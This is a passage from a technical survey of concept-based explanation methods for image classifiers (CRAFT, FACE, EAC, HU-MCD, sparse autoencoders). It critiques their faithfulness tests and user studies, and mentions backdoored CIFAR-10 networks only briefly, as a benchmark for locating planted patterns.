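With a single concept w that is present in the image, the best fit satisfies u|w|² − a·w = 0, so u changes with a at the rate w/|w|². For the "wheel" concept (2, 1, 0), this rate is (0.4, 0.2, 0). Raising the first activation by 1 raises the amount of "wheel" by 0.4, and changing the third has no effect. With several concepts, the equations also include the rule that amounts can't be negative, but the rate of change is found the same way.

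An analyst can combine this rate with the network's derivatives and apply any of the usual gradient-based heatmap methods to one concept at a time. Methods that mask the image, such as RISE, don't need this rate because they recompute u for each masked image.

### The astronaut and the shovel

A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut as "shovel". CRAFT explained this error using only concepts from images that the network classifies as "shovel". It found 25 concepts in crops of those images, then described the astronaut photograph as a mixture of them. "Dirt" and "ski pants" had the most influence on the classification. Fel and colleagues note that the network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers in training.

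The network plausibly mistook the spacesuit for ski pants, but CRAFT can only describe the photograph using concepts from the class "shovel". If the network responded to the spacesuit in a way that is rare for shovel photographs, no concept would represent that response. Non-negative least squares would use the nearest available concept, which might well be "ski pants", and leave the rest as reconstruction error. A large error on the astronaut's legs would suggest that the description fits poorly.

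Changing the photograph would be a more direct test. If the explanation is right, replacing the spacesuit with jeans should lower the score for "shovel", and adding ski trousers to a photograph of someone standing on bare ground should raise it. Fel and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Can people predict what the network will do?

Fel and colleagues also measured whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's answers, using a procedure that some of them had developed earlier. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. The usefulness score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

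This procedure is closer to a test of faithfulness than asking people whether an explanation looks right, because an explanation that identifies the wrong cue should lead participants to wrong predictions.

In the first of three scenarios, a biased network told huskies from wolves. In the second, a network classified leaves by features that are hard for untrained people to see. In the third, a network made confusing mistakes with kit foxes and red foxes.

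| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap method in each scenario | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the first scenario, participants predicted 94% of the network's answers correctly after training with CRAFT, compared with 62% without explanations. This gain suggests that CRAFT's concepts captured the bias. For leaves, CRAFT did only slightly better than the best heatmaps. For foxes, accuracy was 52% with CRAFT and 60% without it, and none of the heatmap methods helped either.

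The CRAFT and ACE groups each had 22 to 32 participants, so small differences may be due to chance. The heatmap scores seem to come from the earlier study, since Fel and colleagues list new participants only for CRAFT and ACE. CRAFT also differs from ACE in its crops, its factorization and its measure of importance, so the comparison can't show which change made it more useful.

### FACE: asking the concepts to preserve the prediction

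NMF minimizes the reconstruction error over all activations, whether or not they affect the prediction. A small error in an activation that strongly affects the prediction can therefore change the network's answer. Suppose a layer has two activations, where the "van" logit is 10 times the second activation and the "car" logit equals the first. An image with activations (5, 0.6) has a "van" logit of 6 and a "car" logit of 5, so the network predicts "van". If NMF reconstructs the activations as (5, 0.4), the squared error is only 0.04, but the "van" logit falls to 4 and the prediction changes to "car".

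Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty for such changes. Their method minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(p‖q),

where p is the list of class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations, and q is the list it computes from the rebuilt ones. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It adds up p log(p/q) over all classes, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the example, the probabilities change from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73), and the divergence is 0.46.

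Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 images from five classes of COCO (a collection of everyday scenes), and 4,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA, sorted by hair colour or the presence of a hat. They used two networks, ResNet-34 and the smaller MobileNetV2, and 25 concepts per class. In the ResNet-34 results below, the insertion and deletion scores are based on accuracy, and higher is better for both.

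| Images | Method | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| | CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| | FACE | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| | CRAFT | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| | FACE | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| | CRAFT | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| | FACE | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

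FACE had the best score in every comparison, including those on MobileNetV2. Its rebuilt activations kept the network's top prediction for every class shown, while CRAFT's kept it for only 40% of the photographs of trains in COCO. Unsurprisingly, ICE usually rebuilt the activations themselves more accurately.

The deletion scores measure how far accuracy falls from its level with all the concepts present. A method that starts at 40% accuracy can't lose more than 40 percentage points, so CRAFT's low starting accuracy on some classes also reduces its deletion score.

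A method can also raise its deletion score by concentrating everything in one concept, since removing that concept then destroys the prediction at once. FACE comes close to this. Bhusal and colleagues measure concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when all concepts are equally important. With 25 concepts, its highest possible value is 0.96, when a single concept has all the importance. FACE scored 0.947 on COCO, which is the value one would get if one concept had 84% of the importance and another had the remaining 16%. They count this as an advantage because short explanations are easier to understand. But an explanation in which one concept does nearly all the work may just amount to "it looks like a train", which is little help to someone looking for parts. (Squaring the contributions, as the Sobol index in effect does, probably exaggerates the concentration.)

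### What the penalty guarantees

Bhusal and colleagues use a result called Pinsker's inequality to show that a small divergence guarantees a small change in the probabilities:

Σ |p − q| ≤ √(2 KL).

In the van example, the left side of the inequality is 0.92 and the right side is 0.96. For FACE's divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet, the right side is 0.66. Moving probability from one class to another changes the sum by twice the amount moved, so the inequality allows an average shift of up to 33 percentage points, which is a loose guarantee. On CelebA the limit is about 10 points.

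The guarantee also depends on the divergence that the method achieves, and it isn't clear that the penalty reduces it on ImageNet. When Bhusal and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, λ, with ResNet-34, the average divergence was 0.302 for every value they tested from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻²⁵ the penalty is practically absent, so 0.302 is what their program achieves with ordinary NMF. Larger weights increased the divergence, to 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and 1.744 at λ = 100,000.

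If the program found the best solution each time, a heavier penalty could never increase the divergence, so the search must be stopping at poor solutions. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching the probabilities of 1,000 classes at once is too difficult. None of these runs reached the 0.220 of the main comparison, although they used the same network, number of images and number of concepts.

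The starting values for U and W made a large difference. For golf balls, random starting values gave a divergence of 1.49 and a deletion score of 0.39, while starting from a simpler factorization of the same activations gave 0.09 and 0.92. FACE's lead over CRAFT on ImageNet may therefore come more from how its program searches for U and W than from the penalty. The penalty is more likely to explain the results on CelebA, where there are only four classes and the deletion and insertion scores kept improving until λ reached about 100,000.

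Even a perfect match between p and q would not show which concepts the network uses, because different sets of concepts can rebuild the same activations. In one example, CRAFT attributed the class "gray hair" to hair, ICE to the forehead and FACE to facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies on faces. It may, since older people are more likely to have grey hair, but a higher score on their tests can't show whether it does. To find out, someone would have to change the hair colour in the photographs without changing the faces, and see whether the prediction changes.

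## EAC and HU-MCD: parts supplied by a segmentation model

ACE's superpixels and CRAFT's random crops can cut across object boundaries. Two later methods, EAC and HU-MCD, get their image segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network that outlines objects and their parts.

### What SAM produces

SAM takes a prompt, such as a single point, and returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to one thing. A point on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, so Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (*Segment Anything*, 2023) designed SAM to return three masks for an ambiguous prompt, each with a confidence score. Three masks are usually enough to cover a whole object, a part and a subpart.

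A program segments a whole photograph by prompting SAM with a grid of 32 × 32 points, which can produce 3,072 masks. It keeps high-confidence masks that barely change when it shifts the threshold for including a pixel, then removes duplicates. This left an average of about 100 masks per photograph across 11 million photographs.

SLIC groups pixels using only colour and position, whereas SAM was trained on outlines that people drew. Mintun and colleagues encouraged them to outline things they could name or describe, starting with the most prominent. SAM can therefore keep a two-colour logo in one piece, or separate a white van from a pale sky. Its masks can also overlap, so a wheel can have its own mask inside the van's.

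This training makes the masks easy to recognise, but it does not involve the classifier being explained. A classifier might identify a zebra from a patch of stripes across the neck and shoulder, or a van from the dark line where the tyre meets the road. SAM may not outline either region. An explanation built from its masks may divide the zebra into head, legs and body even if the classifier does not divide it that way.

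*ConceptScope* (2025) makes a related criticism, that HU-MCD tends to find concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but does poorly on textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft.

SAM may also segment unfamiliar kinds of image poorly. *LCE* (2024) notes that SAM does not work well on ultrasound images without adaptation, and uses versions trained further on medical images. A successor, *SAM 3* (2025), accepts noun phrases and example images as prompts, but performs poorly on terms from unfamiliar domains. An analyst could use it to find every wheel in a set of photographs, but would have to think of wheels first. Ghorbani and colleagues automated the search to avoid this limitation.

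### EAC: a surrogate for a single photograph

*Explain Any Concept* (EAC; Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) treats each SAM mask in a photograph as a concept and scores its effect on the prediction. EAC does not group masks from different photographs, so each explanation is local to one photograph, like a heatmap with better-shaped regions.

The scores are Shapley values, as in ConceptSHAP, but they divide the class probability among the masks. EAC estimates them from random combinations of visible masks. Even with this sampling, Sun and colleagues report that explaining one image took more than 24 hours when they ran a ResNet-50 on every sampled combination.

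They therefore fit a small surrogate to each photograph. Its input, b, is a list with a 1 for each visible mask and a 0 for each hidden one. The surrogate is

f′(b) = f_fc(h(b)),

where h converts the list into a substitute for the classifier's last hidden layer, and f_fc is the classifier's own final layer, which stays fixed. To train h, they hide random combinations of masks, run the real classifier on the results, and adjust h until f′ gives similar probabilities. EAC then calculates the Shapley values from f′, and the whole process takes about four minutes per image.

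Sun and colleagues describe the fitting as "a simple linear neural network learning scheme". If h is linear, each visible mask adds a fixed amount to each class's logit, whatever else is visible, so the surrogate could not represent a rule such as "yes if exactly one of two shapes is present".

### EAC's results

The main comparison used insertion and deletion tests on ImageNet and COCO with a ResNet-50. The rival methods scored superpixels. LIME removes random superpixels and fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs. DeepLIFT traces the output back through the layers. The scores below are areas under the probability curve, as percentages.

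| Test | EAC | LIME | DeepLIFT | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | 83.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 60.4 |
| COCO insertion (higher is better) | 83.4 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 51.5 |
| ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | 23.8 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 54.7 |
| COCO deletion (lower is better) | 16.6 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 44.9 |

In Sun and colleagues' results, LIME is second to EAC on insertion, although they name DeepLIFT as the second-best method. EAC's lead on insertion is therefore 6.8 points on ImageNet and 4.4 on COCO, not the 8.2 and 5.2 they report. Its lead on deletion is only 1.5 and 0.4 points. EAC also led on three other classifiers, including a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

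Large masks may explain some of the lead on insertion. If a single mask covers a whole train, revealing it restores most of the evidence for "train" in one step, while a method that uses superpixels needs several. In one published example, EAC highlights the whole train. That explanation rules out the background as the main evidence but doesn't show which part of the train mattered.

Another experiment kept the SAM masks and replaced the surrogate with an ordinary linear model. The insertion score fell from 81.8 to 78.1 on ImageNet and from 87.1 to 74.9 on COCO, so the surrogate does contribute to the insertion score. These linear scores can't be compared with LIME's superpixel scores from the main experiment to find out what the masks contribute, because EAC's own ImageNet deletion score was 12.5 in this experiment and 23.8 in the main one.

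Explaining a ResNet-50 by hiding regions of an image has a more basic problem. When Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, the network's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". In their deletion test of LIME's explanations, removing the regions LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet-50's predictions no faster than removing randomly chosen ones.

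EAC's test distinguishes between methods, so it must be more informative than that. However, EAC fits its surrogate to images with hidden regions, and the test also hides regions. If the classifier reacts to the hiding itself, the surrogate will learn that reaction and may score well for reproducing it.

A test with a planted clue gives better evidence. In a backdoor attack, someone trains a network to predict a chosen class whenever a particular pattern appears in the image. Sun and colleagues took 250 images with such patterns and removed the three regions that each method ranked highest. This cut the success rate of one attack, BadNet, from 99% to 4% with EAC and to 47% with the best rival. After removal, another attack, TrojanNN, succeeded 4% of the time with EAC and 9% with the best rival.

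EAC seems to have found the patterns, but three SAM masks could cover much of a small CIFAR-10 picture. Removing that much would probably disable the attack even if the ranking were poor. A comparison that removed equal areas would show whether the ranking mattered.

The user study measured which explanations people found easiest to understand. Six graduate students saw explanations from eight methods for 200 images, with three students judging each image. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, choosing EAC for 137 of them and DeepLIFT, the next most popular method, for 13. The students clearly preferred whole, cleanly outlined objects, but they had no way to tell whether the classifier used those objects.

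### HU-MCD: grouping the masks into concepts

HU-MCD (Human-Understandable Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery) looks for concepts that recur across photographs, as ACE does. Grobrugge and colleagues ran SAM on 400 training photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. They used its finest level of segmentation and ignored masks that covered less than 1% of the image.

HU-MCD passes each segment through a ResNet-50 and groups the activations by sparse subspace clustering. It sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per photograph, which ranged from 11 for airliners to 20 for police vans. Clusters with more than 50 segments count as concepts. The concepts are subspaces with a residual, as in MCD.

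Completeness, measured on the weights for each class, ranged from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans, so the residual held 21% to 35% of the weight vector's squared length. These completeness scores are hard to compare with MCD's, because Grobrugge and colleagues report the number of clusters but not the number of dimensions, and larger subspaces can raise completeness by themselves.

In MCD, the exact sum is the logit of a whole photograph. HU-MCD processes each segment separately, so its concept contributions and residual add up to that segment's logit, computed with the rest of the image hidden. The segment logits need not add up to the photograph's logit, because the network normally combines information from neighbouring regions before the last layer.

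### Masking without a grey background

ACE enlarges each segment and pads it with grey. HU-MCD instead keeps the segment at its original size and position and adapts layer masking, a procedure from *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022).

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of its input, using a grid of weights called a kernel. Layer masking carries a record of which positions are visible alongside the activations:

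1. Set the hidden positions to zero. Then fill those next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeat until this border is as wide as the kernel.
2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Mark an output position as visible if its window contained at least one visible input.
4. Pass the outputs and the updated record to the next layer, and start again.
5. At the end, average the activations over the visible positions only.

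The border prevents false edges. Suppose a row of inputs is 6, 4, hidden, hidden, and a filter measures the drop from each number to the next. If zeros fill the gap, the filter measures a drop of 4 at the boundary that nothing in the photograph caused. Layer masking fills both hidden positions with 4 instead, so the drop there is zero.

The final average corrects for the size of the visible region. If 10 of 49 positions are visible and each has an activation of 2, averaging over all 49 would give about 0.41 and make the feature look weak. Averaging over only the 10 visible positions gives 2.

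Balasubramanian and Feizi tested layer masking by removing superpixels from ImageNet photographs in random order. The area under a ResNet-50's accuracy curve was 0.54 with layer masking, 0.42 when the removed superpixels were filled with grey, and 0.35 with black. Much of the accuracy loss in ordinary deletion tests therefore comes from the fill colour.

They also tested whether the network could recognise a hidden object from the shape of the mask. They masked the object along its outline, then cut the mask into four pieces and rearranged them, which kept the area the same but made the shape meaningless. Layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the true outline and the highest with the rearranged mask. This suggests that it reveals less about the object's shape than filling the masked area with grey or black. The difference was especially clear for sunglasses, because a black silhouette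 of sunglasses looks much like the sunglasses themselves.

SAM's masks fit so closely that a border of copied values around a tyre could hide its round shape. HU-MCD therefore changes the procedure by running the first layer on the unmasked photograph and masking only after it. In a ResNet-50, the first kernel is 7 × 7 pixels, so a narrow band of pixels outside the mask still affects the result. If a mask covers more than 25% of the image, HU-MCD shrinks it by the width of the kernel, so that a large background segment is less likely to reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

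HU-MCD overcomes the objections to grey filler and stretched segments, but only partly overcomes the objection that holes have recognisable shapes, because it keeps some of the outline by design. It also lets through some information from outside the segment, and it changes how the network computes its output, even though the weights stay the same. Kumar and Ahuja could include HU-MCD in only one of their three main benchmark tasks because it needs a compatible architecture.

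### Can people tell the concepts apart?

Grobrugge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in an online study with 41 participants. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten examples. Participants matched the region to a concept, marked the concepts they recognised, and described those in one or two words. Each person answered five questions per method, so there were 205 answers for each method.

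| Method | Correct matches | Concepts recognised | Recognised and described uniquely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but often could not tell them apart. Their descriptions help to explain why, since descriptions of different MCD concepts were almost as similar as different people's descriptions of the same one. The average similarity was 0.38 for different concepts and 0.41 for the same concept, where 1 means identical. For HU-MCD, the averages were 0.28 and 0.49.

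The differences in correct matches were large, and those involving HU-MCD were all statistically significant. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which probably raised the averages for all three methods. Some of HU-MCD's advantage may come from the highlighting. MCD highlights blocky regions from a coarse grid, so participants could struggle to see what the highlight covered even if the concept was coherent.

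### Concepts, masking or the test?

To compare faithfulness, Grobrugge and colleagues used 50 validation photographs from each of the ten classes. They assigned each segment to its most active concept and left out segments that matched the residual best. They then removed or added concepts in order of importance, using only those that appeared in at least 75% of the images, and plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden.

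HU-MCD did better than both MCD and ACE on deletion. On insertion, it did about as well as MCD or better, while ACE's results were close to random. Some of HU-MCD's lead over ACE may come from ranking the concepts separately for each photograph, as in MCD's own comparison with ACE.

The methods also seem to have filled the removed regions differently. Kumar and Ahuja list grey for ACE, inpainting (filling the hole from its surroundings) for MCD, and layer masking for HU-MCD. It isn't obvious which method this helps. When Balasubramanian and Feizi removed the most important superpixels first, accuracy fell more slowly with layer masking than with grey, which would count against HU-MCD in a deletion test. When they masked objects along their outlines, which SAM's masks often follow, accuracy fell further with layer masking, which would count in HU-MCD's favour.

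An experiment in the Grobrugge supplement helps separate the effect of HU-MCD's masking from that of its concepts. The researchers repeated the deletion and insertion tests with grey around the segments, once at their original size and once after cropping and enlarging them as ACE does. The two grey versions performed about the same, and both did worse than the new masking, so the masking accounts for part of HU-MCD's advantage.

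The two grey versions gave similar results, so enlarging the segments did little further harm once the grey was there. This suggests that scale and proportions do not play a significant role, contrary to what Grobrugge and colleagues conclude.

A useful further experiment would combine SLIC's superpixels with HU-MCD's masking and ranking. If the results stayed the same, SAM's outlines would be helping readers without making the explanation more faithful. The human study is good evidence that the outlines make concepts easier to recognise, but the deletion results can't show that they match how the classifier divides an image. Kumar and Ahuja used a measure that involves no deletion and found HU-MCD more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts.

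A new classifier can avoid the mismatch by taking the segments as its inputs. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a network that processes each SAM segment separately, scores it for a list of concepts, and combines the segments' evidence into a prediction, so the explanation uses the same segments as the classifier. But this explains only the new classifier. An analyst who wants to know why an existing ResNet-50 recognises police vans still has to find out whether the model uses the parts SAM finds.

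## Sparse autoencoders, FaCT and DisParQ: concepts shared by all classes

ACE, ICE and CRAFT explain one class at a time, so they treat the wheels of a police van and the wheels of a school bus as two unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find one set of concepts for all classes. It is a small network that describes activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It still solves nearly the same problem as k-means and NMF, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*.

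### One problem with different constraints

All these methods approximate a table of activations, A, as

A ≈ UVᵀ.

This is the formula for NMF with V in place of W, so V holds the concepts and U holds their amounts. Each method tries to make the squared error small, but they differ in what they allow U and V to contain:

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise zero |
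| PCA | the columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | U and V have no negative entries |
| SAE | a neural network computes U from A, and each row of U has at most K non-zero entries |

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF on ten ImageNet classes, using the last layer before the class scores (the penultimate layer) in three networks. These are the results for a ResNet-50. Lower is better in every column except the share of zeros, where a higher number means each row needs fewer concepts.

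| Method | Relative error | Share of zeros in U | Instability | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Instability was measured by extracting concepts from different subsets of the images, pairing the most similar ones and checking how far their directions differed. As expected, PCA rebuilds the activations most accurately, but its concepts depend heavily on which images are used. It can also miss a concept that appears in every image of a class, such as a dog's head, because it looks for directions in which the activations vary.

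Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise. That seems fair for this network, since NMF's error is only 0.03 higher than PCA's and its concepts are much more stable. But none of these scores takes the network's prediction into account, so the analyst still has to measure how much each concept matters to it.

### Why several importance measures tie at the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues show that any heatmap method can score the importance of concepts instead of pixels. The analyst passes the rebuilt activations uVᵀ through the rest of the network and measures how the class logit responds to changes in u. They adapted seven heatmap methods this way and compared them by deletion, insertion and μFidelity, which measures how well the importance scores predict the change in the output when random groups of concepts are removed.

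At the penultimate layer, four of the methods have the best possible score on all three tests: Gradient Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE. The reason is that the logit there is just a weighted sum of the activations. If w is the list of weights for the class, b is the bias, and v_i is the direction of concept i, then

logit = u₁(v₁ · w) + u₂(v₂ · w) + … + u_k(v_k · w) + b.

Removing concept i always changes the logit by its own term, u_i(v_i · w), whichever other concepts are present. Removing concepts in order from the largest term to the smallest therefore lowers the logit fastest. Gradient × Input multiplies the amount of a concept by the derivative of the logit, which gives exactly this term. Occlusion, which measures the drop when the concept is removed, gives the same number, as does Integrated Gradients when it starts from zero. RISE averages the logit over random masks,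 which adds the same constant to every score and rescales them all equally, so the order stays the same.

The measures in ACE and CRAFT can get the order wrong. Suppose an image has these concepts and the bias is zero:

| Concept | Amount | Derivative | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| logo | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| sky | 5 | −1 | −5 |

TCAV relies on the derivative alone, which ranks the wheel above the logo, although removing the logo lowers the logit more. The Sobol index depends on the squares of the contributions, so it ranks the sky first, even though removing the sky raises the logit from 2 to 7.

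This is a good reason to prefer the four methods at this layer, but it isn't evidence that the concepts are correct, because the same argument would apply to random directions. The four methods also tie, so these tests give no reason to prefer one over another.

In a ResNet-50, the quality of both the concepts and the importance scores generally improved towards the last layer, and Fel and colleagues recommend working there. However, the network may already have merged a part with its surroundings by that depth, which would make the part harder to find. CRAFT uses recursion to address this problem.

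Contributions also vary between images, so they can show which concept matters most in each one. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly. An orange misclassified as a lemon scored highly for peel texture, which is a plausible reason for the mistake.

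### Training one dictionary for every class

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For a list of activations a, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc) and â = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction in activation space. Training adjusts the weights so that â is close to a and few features are active.

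Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a simple recipe. The classifier was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, which recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last grid of activations has 49 positions with 768 numbers each. Sharma treated every position as a separate example and trained an SAE with 8,192 features to minimise

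(mean squared error) + 0.01 × (mean size of the features).

The second term pushes most features to zero. It also makes the active ones smaller than they should be, so many researchers now use a TopK SAE, which drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest features for each position.

SAEs can handle large datasets because they train on small batches, like other neural networks. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used all 1.28 million training images in ImageNet. Its models included DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs. DINOv2 divides each image into 196 patches, so the SAE trained on about 250 million lists of activations, one per patch, in each of 50 passes through the data. Unlike ordinary NMF, an SAE also accepts negative activations, which are common in transformers.

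A shared dictionary lets an analyst compare classes. For example, if the same "wheel" feature is active for vans and buses, the analyst can compare how much it adds to each logit. A shared dictionary also removes a limitation of CRAFT, which had to describe the astronaut using only concepts from pictures classified as "shovel". But a dictionary with thousands of entries is too long for anyone to check by eye.

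Training on all classes does not guarantee that the classes will share features, either. Sharma examined eight features closely, and for three of them, the 50 patches with the highest activations all came from a single family of aircraft. One responded mostly to rear landing gear, but only on Boeing 737s.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

An explanation should not depend on the random seed used in training. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs four times on the same data, changing only the seed, and matched the concepts across runs as closely as possible. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched concepts was 0.54. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run; the best match had a similarity of 0.58.

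They read the average as meaning that roughly half the concepts reappear and the other half are new, but it could also result from most concepts shifting somewhat. Either way, two analysts could explain the same network differently, even if their dictionaries rebuild its activations equally well.

Their remedy, the Archetypal SAE, restricts where concepts can point. Each concept must be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres with K-means. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each average:

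concept = (weighted average of the centres) + (correction of limited size).

The table gives results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. Convex NMF is a form of NMF that allows negative activations.

| Method | Variance explained | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |

The relaxed version therefore combines the accuracy of an SAE with the stability of an older method. Some of that stability may come from the initialization, because the published pseudocode starts every concept at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the same centres begin with the same concepts. Stability also doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, since it can have the same errors in every run.

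Fel and colleagues tested the concepts on collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, by checking whether each object got its own concept. Using DINOv2's activations, the relaxed version detected objects with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for a TopK SAE and 77% for K-means. The lower scores are less impressive than they look because, if all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" for a given object would be right for 56% of images with a set of nine objects and 80% with a set of twenty. The relaxed version is clearly better, but the test uses whole objects, and the number to find is given in advance.

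Another test measured how closely the concepts line up with a classifier's weights for each class. On a ResNet-50 with 32,000 concepts, the average alignment was 0.62 for the relaxed version and 0.31 for a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues count high alignment as a success because the concepts then affect the output. High alignment can also be a drawback for finding parts, because a concept that points exactly along the weights for "rabbit" amounts to "looks like a rabbit" and doesn't pick out a part.

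### Do the features respond to parts?

On DINOv2, the relaxed version found separate concepts for rabbits' ears, faces and paws, which the TopK SAE separated less clearly. It also found a concept for dogs' shadows and another that was active for barbers but not for their clients, both of which a hand-written list of parts would probably have left out.

A feature rarely responds to only one part. Sharma's feature for flap track fairings (the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism) also responded to other areas of the fuselage, and the landing-gear feature sometimes responded to engines. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) adds that the usual way of naming a feature, by looking at the images that activate it most, can fail when the feature does not correspond to a particular place in the image.

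Even a perfect name would describe only what activates a feature, not what the feature does to the output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore argues that explanations should be understandable and also allow controlled experiments and precise changes to the model's behaviour. Two common experiments are ablation, which sets a feature to zero and measures what changes, and steering, which adds some of the feature's direction to the activations.

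### Features that match but do nothing

Measuring how often a well-matched feature fails these experiments requires a network whose true features are known. Bal (2026) built one for *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit that used synthetic data and no images. Each input had 32 numbers, each with a 95% chance of being zero. Bal trained a small network to compress them into 8 activations and then reconstruct them. It learned to represent 22 of the 32 numbers and dropped the rest.

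Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8 activations. An input counted as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with that of some SAE feature. Bal then ablated and steered the matching features and traced the effects to the network's output.

In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching features were inert, meaning they never activated when their input was present. In a well-trained one, 2 of the 22 were inert. Some inert features had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1.

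Ignoring the sign explains some of these cases. A network with too few dimensions may store two inputs in opposite directions along one line, such as A at +1 and B at −1. An SAE feature pointing towards +1 matches both inputs if we ignore the sign. But when B is present, the activation is −1, so ReLU turns the feature off and ablating it changes nothing. Subtracting the feature's direction from the activations still makes the network behave as if B were present.

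Bal measures the precision of such steering with a specificity ratio, which compares the effect on the intended output with the effect on the others. In five pairs of this kind, the ratio was between 143 and 310 while ablation had no effect, so a feature can be useless for detecting something and still be very good at controlling it. Checking the sign would expose these false matches, but it would not help with another cause that Bal found in poorly trained TopK SAEs, where the right feature repeatedly drops out of the k largest activations.

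The audit also suggests that low reconstruction error is not reliable evidence that an SAE has recovered the inputs. A TopK SAE that could use 13 features at a time had about one thirty-fourth the error of an SAE limited to 4, but it recovered only 11% of the 22 inputs, while the SAE limited to 4 recovered all of them. On average, fewer than two of the 32 inputs were present at once, so the extra features probably fitted mixtures of inputs.

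Bal describes this toy network as the easy case. In a small check on GPT-2, a language model, 7 of 83 concepts had matches, and 1 of the 7 was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, and neither experiment shows how common the problem is in image classifiers.

### The same experiment on pictures of aircraft

Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Bal's test can't be repeated exactly on one. In June 2026, Sharma ran a similar test on the eight aircraft features, which had been picked by hand because they looked like recognisable parts. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches where it was most active. One experiment blurred each patch and its neighbours in the photograph, a region of up to 3 × 3 patches. The other set the feature to zero at all 49 positions and passed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the classifier.

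| Change | Average fall in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the feature | 4.503 | 22% |
| Blur a random region | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The features were active and had more effect than random ones, so they are not inert in Bal's sense. But their effects were tiny, and even the strongest feature, which responded to the wings and engines of Boeing 747s, lowered the logit by only 0.237.

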